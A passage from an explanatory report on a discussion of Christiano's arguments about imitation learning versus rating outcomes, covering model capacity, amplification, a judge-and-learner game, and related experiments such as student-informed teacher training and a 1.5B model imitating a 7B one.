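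In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that a model with limited resources has to reduce some errors at the expense of others. We can therefore infer little about what a real model will learn from what a perfect predictor can do. For a limited learner, this brings back the problem of near-misses from the block-stacking example.

### Is model capacity the real issue?

The participant who proposed the Wasserstein metric doubted that capacity was a serious obstacle. If the robot is physically too slow, the human can operate the same robot by remote control and will be just as slow. If the network is too small, developers can presumably use a larger one.

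In one reply, a participant listed other reasons why a robot might not learn a policy that its hardware allows: too little data, training that gets stuck in a poor solution, or earlier experience that contains nothing like the human's behaviour. Not all of these would make the robot copy the human's failures. But some difference between human and robot would probably remain, and imitation would then reward the wrong behaviour, whereas rating the results would reward the right one. The participant also predicted that AI will become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk before it can imitate a human exactly. Another participant answered the doubt about capacity by pointing to amplification, where the target keeps growing until it exceeds any given model's capacity.

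The language-model student fell far short of a teacher with the same architecture, which supports the longer list of causes. A larger network would not reliably get around Christiano's argument, because the argument applies to any learner that fails to copy its expert, whatever the reason.

### Thought experiments and tests

Christiano's posts on mimicry contain arguments and thought experiments, but no experiments with trained systems. He cites one practical lesson from adversarial networks for his game, that the judge and the learner need to stay at roughly the same level. This could be hard when Arthur is weak, since Eva must also be good enough to recognise success.

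*Student-Informed Teacher Training* comes closest to testing a supervisor that adapts to its learner. Its teacher learned to reach the target by a route the student could follow. But the experiment had no human demonstrator or judge, and the student was limited mainly by missing information.

Imitating a slightly better 7B model also made a real language model, JustRL-1.5B, less accurate. This fits Christiano's warning, although JustRL-1.5B's size may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

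The disagreement about amplification is harder to settle with existing results, because it concerns many rounds of imitation with a growing target. Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky that they look for simple tasks where their intuitions differed and run experiments on them.
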